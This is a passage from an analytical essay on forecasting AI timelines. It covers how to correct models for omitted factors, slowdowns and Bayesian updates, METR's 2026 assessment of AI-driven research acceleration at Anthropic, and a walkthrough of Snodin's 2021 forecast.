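In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Lifland both shifted his forecast later and widened it. He moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Shifting the whole forecast by the same amount would have moved the 90th percentile only to about 2064. Kokotajlo only widened his forecast, which included a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026.

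The right correction depends on what the model leaves out.

If a model omits **a step that every route to the milestone must pass through**, its forecast should shift later. Until August, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI after somebody finds a better algorithm. Including this step made very fast progress after AC less likely. Forecasters who notice such a gap but can't fix the model can add their best guess of the delay to every date.

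If a number in the model could be wrong in either direction, such as the growth rate of effective compute, that is a reason to widen the forecast's interval. It is best to do this by dividing and multiplying the median wait by a larger factor, because the milestone can't arrive before today. Suppose your median wait is three years and your 80% interval runs from one year to nine, a factor of three each way. If you raise the factor to five, the interval runs from about seven months to fifteen years. The early end moves by about five months and the late end by six years, even though the factor is the same in both directions.

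**An obstacle that may not exist** should be modeled as a mixture of two forecasts, one with the delay and one without. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with long timelines usually expect AI to need data from fields outside AI research before it can match experts there. If you think there is a 30% chance that this need delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by ten years, you would shift 30% of your distribution ten years later and leave the rest alone. Shifting everything by the average delay of three years would rule out the earliest dates, which you still consider 70% as likely as before.

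Sometimes an omission makes only one end of the distribution wrong. Halstead's model left out AI's effect on chip design and production, and that effect would make a very long gap between AC and TED-AI unlikely. Halstead therefore capped the gap in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal chances. A simulated gap of eight years had a 25% chance of becoming two years, a 25% chance of becoming five, and a 50% chance of staying at eight. Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum gap, to allow for unknown steps that can't happen in parallel.

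### Do unknown factors have to delay AI?

Forecasters often treat "unknown unknowns" as a reason to move their dates later. As with the planning fallacy, a model contains the steps its author thought of, but the real project turns out to have others. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the original *AI 2027* models alongside both researchers' final forecasts for a superhuman coder. Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, and he settled on 2030. Both of Jurkovic's had a median of 2027, and Jurkovic settled on 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got a median of 2032 from one of the models and settled on 2033. All of these adjustments were toward later dates, and subsequent fixes to mistakes in the models also moved their medians later.

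Omissions can also make a model's forecast too slow. The Castle Bravo designers left out a reaction that turned out to supply most of the bomb's energy, and models of AI progress have left out speed-ups. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. It now seems to be about 20 times as long. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR's eventual estimate for Anthropic was a factor of about 2.

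An omitted factor should lower a forecast's probability if it is another requirement, and raise it if it is another route to the same goal. Suppose a model covers one component of a project and estimates a 50% chance that it will be ready by 2030. If the project also needs two other components, each independent and equally likely to be ready, the chance of having all three is 12.5%. If the two are instead alternatives to the first, the chance of having at least one is 87.5%. Building projects mostly have requirements, which is why they overrun. AI research has both requirements and alternative routes, since any company would need enough chips, but researchers who run into one obstacle can try something else.

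Lifland's December corrections reflect this difference. He lengthened his forecast for AC but shortened his estimate of the time from AC to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). The model gave a 43% chance that this would take less than three years. He raised it to 60% because the model left out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy, and because he thought AI companies with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power. He still expected unknown mistakes to point toward slower progress at this stage, but thought the other factors mattered more.

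A vague worry that the model must be missing something is a good reason to widen a forecast, but a weaker reason to move its median. How to move the median depends on the milestone. The surprises of 2026 were mostly about software and AI research, which suggests that models may have been too slow for AC and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). As Tadepalli argues, METR's report provides no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Transformative AI (TAI) also has to change the world, which leaves still more room for unmodelled delays.

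### The dispute over intuitive corrections

Some people think forecasters shouldn't correct their models by intuition at all. One of titotal's objections to the *AI 2027* forecast concerned RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, which predicted that AI would roughly match the best humans in 2026, but they then used their own judgment for the date. Lifland and Jurkovic report that Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, partly because three months had passed without a new top score. titotal thought they should have used the curve's date. After the forecasters updated their model, titotal wrote that most of the objections still stood.

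Lifland replied that he strongly favoured adjusting a quantitative model's results by intuition. The fitted curve depended on judgment anyway. Nobody knew the highest possible score on RE-Bench, so the forecasters assumed about 2.0, and changing this by 0.25 moved the predicted date by about half a year. Lifland saw no sense in fitting a curve that levelled off at 0.5 when reference solutions already scored 1.0. He agreed that the forecasters should have made their adjustments clearer. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

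The strongest criticism came from a commenter on Lifland's reply, who wrote that if the result is very sensitive to inputs you choose because they feel right, "you might as well draw the graph by hand". On this view, the model adds little to the fact that some well-informed people expect AI soon. Their expectation is evidence, but of a different kind from a trend that would have given the same date whoever extended it.

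Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned the inputs to his existing beliefs to some extent, but said the modelling had also changed those beliefs. Kokotajlo had moved his median later, to 2028, largely because of the model. This is a reasonable defence, because a model that doesn't decide the date by itself is still useful if it can change its author's mind.

Ord and colleagues call the tendency to reach the answer you wanted expectation bias. A correction is an easy place for it to hide, because you already know the model's result and how far it is from your own view. You can check how much influence the model really had by comparing three dates: your estimate before running it, its output and your final forecast. The model's influence is

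(final − before) / (output − before).

Suppose you expected AC in 2034, the model gives 2028, and your corrections bring you to 2033. The model has moved you one-sixth of the way to its date. That may be right if you have good reasons to distrust it, but if the fraction is close to zero every time, you aren't really using the model.

It also helps to list the omissions, with a direction and rough size for each, before seeing the model's output, and then to check that the model doesn't already allow for them. One of the *AI 2027* models included a term for unknown gaps between benchmark tasks and real work, with a median of 5.5 months for Lifland and three for Jurkovic. Adding a further delay for unknown factors would double-count those gaps unless it covers something else, such as errors in the model's structure.

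Forecasters have more reason to trust their intuition if it has a track record. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he had learned to trust his sense of where AI was heading, partly because he had based an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, almost entirely on intuition. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, agrees that the scenario's technical predictions held up, but finds that most of its political and cultural ones did not. Such a record supports using intuition to correct forecasts of AI capabilities, but not forecasts of how governments will respond.

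### Putting slowdowns back in

The biggest thing many timelines deliberately omit is a slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies. *AI 2027* and the November update by Lifland and colleagues both assumed that this would not happen. *AI 2027* also assumed no large catastrophe or major supply disruption. Mowshowitz notes that timelines will be longer if companies or governments limit or pause frontier AI development.

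Forecasters correct for what their models omit with the weighted average introduced earlier. The slowdown's start date also matters, because a slowdown can only delay events that haven't happened when it begins.

The illustrative curve from the start, which has a 43% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a median of 2031, can serve as a forecast without a slowdown. If a slowdown began in January 2028 and delayed any later arrival by three years, the 6% chance of arrival in 2027 wouldn't change. The cumulative chance of arrival would stay at 6% until the end of 2030, reach 21% by the end of 2031 and then follow the original curve three years late.

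| Chance of the slowdown | Arrival by the end of 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 2031 |
| 10% | 39% | 2032 |
| 30% | 32% | 2033 |
| 50% | about 25% | 2033 |

This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly. In reality, rapid progress would probably alarm people and make a slowdown more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is on a fast path, with an 80% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes, and a 50% chance that it is on a slow path, with a 10% chance. The forecast without intervention is 45%. Now suppose a slowdown has a 50% chance on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow one, and would prevent TED-AI from arriving by that date. Overall, a slowdown has a 30% chance. Multiplying 45% by 70% gives 31.5%, but the correct answer is

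0.5 × 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10% = 24.5%.

The simple method fails because "if there is no slowdown" can mean two things. A model that assumes nobody intervenes gives TED-AI a 45% chance. But if you learned in 2028 that nobody had intervened, that would be some evidence that AI was on the slow path, so the chance would be only 35%. The formula needs the second kind of estimate, which gives 0.7 × 35% = 24.5%, but most timeline models provide the first.

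Other conditional questions have the same ambiguity. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A victory might change the market, but it might also be a sign that the economy was already weak. The safest approach is to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately for fast and slow progress, as in the calculation above, and then add up the results.

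Estimating that chance means forecasting politics, and Nardo argues that people who forecast AI well have a much worse record on politics than on capabilities. It therefore helps to try several values, as in the table. Someone deciding whether to impose a slowdown should use the forecast that assumes none, because the unconditional forecast already includes a guess about what they will decide.

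## How should a forecast change with new evidence?

A forecast should change when you learn something you couldn't have predicted. This means the probability you give today should equal the average of the probabilities you might give tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to give each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies this rule to AI. Someone who can already tell that smarter systems will make them more worried should be more worried now.

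The rule limits how far you can expect your forecast to move. If you give TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, the chance that you will later give it 50% can't be more than 20%, because 20% × 50% already accounts for the whole 10%. Someone who sees an even chance that next year's models will raise their forecast to 50% should be at 25% or more today.

### When a year passes and nothing arrives

The rule holds for probabilities but not for medians, which tend to move later as time passes. Take the illustrative curve from the start, with a 6% chance of arrival in 2027, 43% by the end of 2030 and a median of 2031. Suppose 2027 ends without the milestone and you have learned nothing else. You remove the 6% and scale up the rest, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 43% to 37/94, or 39%. This obeys the rule, since 6% × 100% + 94% × 39.4% = 43%. But the median has moved to 2032,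 and it keeps moving:

| No arrival by the end of | Median | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2031 | 5 |
| 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| 2028 | 2034 | 6 |
| 2029 | 2035 | 6 |
| 2030 | 2037 | 7 |
| 2031 | 2040 | 9 |

The same probability distribution can put a milestone five years away in 2026 and nine years away at the end of 2031, though the change can look like making excuses. Each early year without the milestone makes it more likely that the true date lies in the long tail.

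In practice, every year brings some news. If the Automated Coder (AC) has to come before Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), ending a year with no sign of AC is stronger evidence against TED-AI arriving the next year than the table accounts for.

### Reweighting by Bayes' rule

Suppose you give two models equal weight, and then an event happens that the first model had given a 30% chance and the second 5%. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the event. This gives 15% and 2.5%, which rescale to about 86% and 14%. If the first model gives the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the second gives it 10%, your forecast rises from 35% to 53%, before you revise either model.

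New evidence should change the weights you give your models only if the models assigned it different probabilities beforehand. If you weight two models equally and both gave an event a 30% chance, the weights stay at 50/50 after it happens, however striking it was. Writing down what each model predicts for things you will see within a year, such as revenue or coding uplift, is therefore useful.

You can update your trust in a single model the same way. In the example from the section on model error, the AI Futures Project's model had an 80% chance of being sound. The recent speed-up at Anthropic had a 4% chance of happening if the model was sound and a 30% chance if it wasn't. Given the speed-up, the chance that the model is sound drops to (0.8 × 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 35%.

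That calculation assumes that the speed-up is real. If you are only 60% sure of it, your forecast should be a weighted average of the 35% and the 85% you would believe if there were no speed-up, which comes to about 55%. So doubts about a measurement should shrink the update, but they are no reason to skip it.

### How three forecasters moved

In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI (TAI) was about 2050, and in 2022 it was about 2040. In November 2026, she called METR's study of Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She works at METR but had no part in the study. She wrote that if the acceleration measured in the study compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

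Kokotajlo moved further and sooner. His median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by the end of 2020 it was 2030. It later reached 2027, then slipped back. These are his more recent medians alongside Lifland's:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Spring 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
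| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland has given reasons for each change in his forecast. He moved from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 because the two *AI 2027* models gave earlier dates than he expected. In July 2025 he moved to 2033, after corrections to those models and a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers. By November 2025 he had moved to 2035 because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. Most of the four-year delay from 2031 to 2035 therefore came from rebuilding the model. Very little of it came from seven months passing, since he had given almost no probability to arrival in 2025.

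The 2026 moves back toward shorter timelines were based more on observation. After METR revised its method and new models stayed on the fast trend, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change revised his judgment of what AC requires, and it came from the same model release that had lengthened the measured horizon. Using one model's success both as progress toward AC and as a reason to lower the requirement is legitimate only if it gave him two separate pieces of evidence.

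If Lifland's updates were unbiased, the direction of one shouldn't help you predict the direction of the next. His six updates since December 2024 moved his forecast earlier, later, later, earlier, earlier, earlier. That is three streaks, and six coin flips give three or fewer streaks half the time. So there is no sign that he updates too slowly or too quickly, though six updates are too few to show much.

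You can also check the size of your changes. If you start at probability *p* and follow the rule until the question resolves, the squares of all your changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). For a 40% forecast, that total is 0.24, which equals 24 moves of ten points each. Corrections to the *AI 2027* time-horizon model cut its chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The square of that change is 0.0625, about a quarter of the expected total of 0.2475, which is a lot for one round of code review. A forecaster can avoid most of that movement by holding a wider distribution than the code produces, as Lifland did.

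Over the longer run, the changes in forecasts look less like noise. Cotra, Kokotajlo, Metaculus forecasters and the surveyed researchers all moved from later dates to earlier ones. The speed of AI progress after 2020 surprised all of them, so their shifts amount to roughly one observation, not four. The shifts are still some evidence that people who began with distant dates updated too little at each step, and Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress is a documented case.

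### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario with dates lets you check a forecaster long before the final milestone. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, did well. Nardo credits it with predicting that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering and that the largest training run in 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. But Astral Codex Ten lists some events that came sooner than predicted. The US limited chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. A predicted wave of AI propaganda had not appeared by 2025.

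There has been less time to test *AI 2027* against events. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially everything the scenario had dated to August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and put progress about a month behind. The scenario came out on April 3, 2025, so events took about six months to cover five months of the story, which is 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder, which the scenario dates to March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive between four and five months late.

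Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, but the individual measures varied widely. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, pointed out that their estimate of uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while revenue was at 80%. Benchmark scores and data-center construction raised the average. One of the scenario's forecasters replied that revenue had since passed the prediction.

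Uplift is the measure that matters most for automating research, so in early 2026 a skeptic had good reason to discount the 65%. By November the same kind of measure had reversed, with Lifland and colleagues calculating from METR's findings that the AI-driven speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew extremely fast in under a year, or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

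### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November revision is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked with the company's data from August 12 to October 29. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews.

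METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

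That interval reflects the scatter of the points around one chosen line, and the choice of line adds more uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

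METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The public can't check this estimate, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster."

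When evidence is redacted, you have to rely on METR's judgment, much as you would rely on a panel of experts. How much this should change your forecast depends partly on how often such a team would reach this conclusion if it were false. METR had reviewed the hidden evidence and had no stake in a high number. But it said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

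### What the AI Futures Project did with it

Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Progress was at 1.9 times the old pace, and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. The August model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance.

They then left the model and its inputs unchanged and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. This applies Bayes' rule to individual runs, giving zero weight to any run that doesn't match the estimate. The median date for SAR in the remaining histories was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because it ruled out the histories in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

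Filtering can only select from histories that the model already contains. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of runs reach the observed speed-up, and they do so through unusual combinations of inputs. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. If Anthropic sped up for a reason that the model leaves out, the surviving runs match the speed but have the wrong cause, and the February 2027 forecast based on them is also wrong.

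The simpler methods listed earlier don't use the simulation, and most give later dates. Two of them extend the recent growth of research taste (July or September 2027) or of automated research tasks (late 2027). These dates could be too late because they assume no further speed-up from automation. The method based on the ECI gives December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up has come since. Extending the uplift that staff report gives the latest date, mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may rise too slowly here, but that the reported uplift may be too high.

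All the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

Lifland and colleagues also asked why the evidence had differed so much from their model's predictions. They tried different inputs and changes to the model's structure, and the leading possible explanations include how it treats coding just short of AC. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, which is a reason for caution about their new dates. When nobody knows why a model failed, you can give it less weight, but you can't be sure that a filtered version has removed the fault.

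### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of progress requires a far larger speed-up in researchers' labor. Effective compute grows through bigger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of normal growth, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double total growth. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on trend, labor has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms to allow for uncertainty, which gives 4 to 9 for labor. Fast progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after months of it the required speed-up in labor is perhaps 10 times.

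Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of up to 12x in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji reactions. METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence.

Tadepalli thinks the required figure is implausible. Making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers in the same proportion, because extra people duplicate work and have to coordinate. On the usual assumption, making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people. If AI made Anthropic's researchers that much faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount. That corresponds to a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12.

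OpenAI's question compared its best current AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the answer understates the full effect. The answer also comes from a different company. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is too large for those differences to explain easily.

The square in Cotra's calculation depends on experiment compute staying on trend, and Tadepalli doubts that it did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. If experiment compute were at twice its trend level, it would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold by itself, and the labor speed-up needed for METR's result would fall by half.

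Other skeptics, including the economists Imas and Garicano, argue more broadly that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports similar doubts from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who pointed to the redactions and to compute spending, which is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. These staff work for Anthropic's rivals, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. If spending drives the acceleration, progress will slow when spending does, and AI is getting too much of the credit.

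The disagreement about real-world tasks is also unresolved. Naam found a large and widening gap between METR's benchmark and the tasks that companies give their agents. Redwood Research puts the gap at a factor of two or three and does not see it growing rapidly. If Naam is right, even an accurate measure of benchmark progress is weak evidence of when AI can replace researchers.

### Was the update late, or too large?

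Mowshowitz argues that people should have made many of these updates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress all along. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario instead of a possibility.

There were earlier signs. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that AI had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. In its own documents, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and at 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

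Some of these signs were weaker evidence than they look in hindsight. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and not to AI doing research. Kwa's result assumed the extra lines of code were as good as the old ones, and others at METR disagreed with it. By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.3, which Ryan Greenblatt already expected for the year.

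Revenue was ambiguous evidence too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold rate in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

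Listening to Anthropic wouldn't have settled the matter either. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and KSL reports that METR thinks the public report understated the acceleration. The system cards support Mowshowitz better. A forecaster who had written down "less than 4%" for a speed-up of 1.7 in August should have revised the model when Anthropic published a figure of 1.5, without waiting for METR. METR added an outside check, data from unreleased models and the estimate of AI's share.

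Tadepalli finds the reaction to the report "suspiciously asymmetric", which the updating rule can help test. Suppose you give SAR a 30% chance by the end of 2027, and there is a 4% chance of seeing evidence that would raise this to 60%. Then failing to see it should lower your forecast only to (30% − 4% × 60%)/96%, or 28.8%. A rare surprise should therefore produce many tiny moves toward later dates, then one large jump toward earlier ones. The asymmetry becomes suspicious if the same people ignore evidence of similar quality for later dates, such as OpenAI's survey, or Google DeepMind's return to near the front despite research automation that Tadepalli likens to OpenAI's rather than Anthropic's.

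Mowshowitz's own forecast, a little under 50% for SAR in 2027, is close to what a partial update gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 60% chance METR is roughly right about AI's contribution. If it is right, you give SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and if it is wrong, 20%. Your forecast would then be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%. You would reach 60% only if you had no doubts about METR's estimate, and you haven't seen the main evidence for it.

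## What does a complete forecast look like, step by step?

In 2021 Ben Snodin, who called himself a non-expert, spent about 40 hours estimating when AI would transform the world. His report, *My attempt to think about AI timelines*, is unusual because it gives every weight and correction, so you can see how each choice affected the answer.

### Snodin's forty hours

Snodin's inside view began with whether AGI would be transformative. He gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't cause a global catastrophe, 70% that it wouldn't cause extraordinary economic growth, and 90% that it wouldn't change the world to a similar degree in some other way. Multiplying these gives a 57% chance that AGI would not lead to transformative AI (TAI), which he treated as TAI never arriving.

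He split the other 43% again, giving a 30% chance that neural networks would basically work and a 70% chance that they wouldn't. If they worked, he used Cotra's biological anchors with more cautious numbers. If they didn't, he guessed a 15% chance of TAI by 2050 and 50% by 2200. With these choices, the inside view's total probability of TAI by 2050 could be at most 0.43 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.15), or 17%, even if working neural networks were certain to deliver TAI by then.

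His outside view was a weighted average:

| Source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Davidson's framework, using only the reference class most like TAI | 30% |
| Davidson's framework with Davidson's numbers | 20% |
| Cotra's biological anchors with her numbers | 20% |
| AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers | 10% |
| Two people with short timelines (Kokotajlo 7%, an unnamed person 3%) | 10% |
| One person with long timelines, Nuño Sempere, with the probabilities halved | 10% |

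He halved Sempere's numbers because they were for AGI, and he guessed that Sempere gave AGI about a 50% chance of being transformative. Only Davidson's half of the mixture is an outside view in the narrow sense. Cotra's model is an inside view, and the remaining 30% is deference.

Snodin then listed the biases that might affect him and sorted them by whether correcting for them would make his dates later or earlier, and his curve wider or narrower. He let some cancel others and chose the corrections by gut feeling. He moved the inside view three years later and multiplied its probabilities by 1.1, and he moved the outside view seven years later. These corrections felt like an inside view, so he also kept an uncorrected version of the outside view. He gave a final weight of 20% to the corrected inside view, 40% to the corrected outside view and 40% to the uncorrected one.

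| By | TAI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 7% |
| 2040 | 14% | 17% |
| 2050 | 21% | 25% |
| 2100 | 37% | 43% |

Moving the curves later left a gap at the start, so he drew the part before 2030 by judgment.

The corrections changed little. The weighted average delay across the three parts was 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 7, or 3.4 years. The TAI curve rises by about 0.7 points a year in the 2040s, so the delay lowered the 2050 figure by a little over two points.

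It was also probably in the wrong direction. Lifland was making a similar correction at the time. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median in 2021 was 2060, and he assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety lean toward short timelines. A year later he moved his median to 2050, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks.

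### What drove the result

Snodin thought the result depended most on which forecasts he included in the outside view, nearly all of them from his own community, and on how he weighted the inside view against the outside view. He called that weighting "pretty arbitrary". For TAI, the result also depended somewhat on the 57%. He thought he had probably made at least one mistake in the arithmetic or code, but didn't expect it to matter much.

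Before the exercise, his gut estimate of the median for TAI was about 2100 on his inside view and about 2070 overall. Afterwards, he gave TAI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 on his inside view and about 40% overall. He attributed the change mainly to a more pessimistic gut feeling, to published forecasts being less aggressive than he had assumed, and to realizing that many of them were about AGI. He still wasn't sure how much he believed the numbers.

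Commenters mostly objected to the 57%. One thought even 10% would be hard to justify, since factories could mass-produce intelligent labor that then improved robots and solar panels. Snodin thought automation was hard partly because of his own work on an automated trading system and a half-remembered argument of Hanson's about the steady pace of automation. The commenter replied that Hanson expects growth of more than 400,000% a year once machines can fully replace human workers.

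This disagreement was partly about definitions. Snodin's definition of AGI only required it to match people at "a significant fraction" of cognitive tasks, while the commenter was thinking of something more like a complete human mind. Snodin agreed that under the stronger definition he should give AGI a higher chance of being transformative, and probably expect it later.

Another commenter noticed that Snodin deferred heavily to other people about when AGI would arrive but hardly at all about whether it would be transformative. Snodin replied that the 57% belonged to his inside view, which got only a fifth of the weight. That is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but he was still inconsistent. He thought that other people typically gave AGI about a 90% chance of leading to TAI. If he had given their view 80% of the weight on this question too, his own 43% would have become 0.8 × 90% + 0.2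 × 43%, or 81%. That would have nearly doubled his inside view and added three or four points to the final forecast for 2100. The number that commenters argued about most had a fairly small effect because Snodin had already given most of the weight to other forecasts.

The same commenter objected to entries such as "10% on short timelines people" because they include whichever forecasts happen to be around, regardless of how well the forecasters reason. Snodin agreed that addressing this would improve the process. It would be better to name the forecasters and explain why their reasoning deserves the weight.

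### An illustrative forecast for December 2026

The forecast below illustrates the method and is not a recommendation. It estimates how likely Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is to arrive by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2050, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

**The base rate.** Davidson's formula, with 299 imaginary failures and 70 real ones, gives probabilities of 4/373, 9/378 and 24/393 for the three dates, or about 1%, 2.4% and 6%. Davidson's definition of AGI is close enough to TED-AI that these figures need no conversion.

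**The causal model.** In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They covered only that date, so the later ones come from an older curve that Kokotajlo published early in 2026. Ord's essay for Forethought divides that curve by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. The curve reaches 50% in December 2030 and 90% after 2050. Interpolating between these points gives about 73% by 2035 and about 89% by 2050.

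To join the two, take 50% for the end of 2027, the middle of the November range, and assume that if 2027 passes without TED-AI, the older curve applies from then on. This is reasonable because a quiet 2027 would suggest that the evidence behind the November update was misleading. The older curve had roughly 13% by the end of 2027, which leaves 87%, and 37 points of that fell in 2028–2030. The new figure for 2030 is therefore

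50% + 50% × 37/87 = 71%.

The same calculation gives 84% by 2035 and 94% by 2050.

This curve is only partly a model output. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters also draw on intuition to form their overall views.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and the accompanying dates imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The institute gives no figures for 2030 or 2035. A smooth (lognormal) curve through the published points gives about 3% by 2030 and 12% by 2035, while a straight line from zero to the 2039 figure gives 6% and 14%. The example uses the smooth curve.

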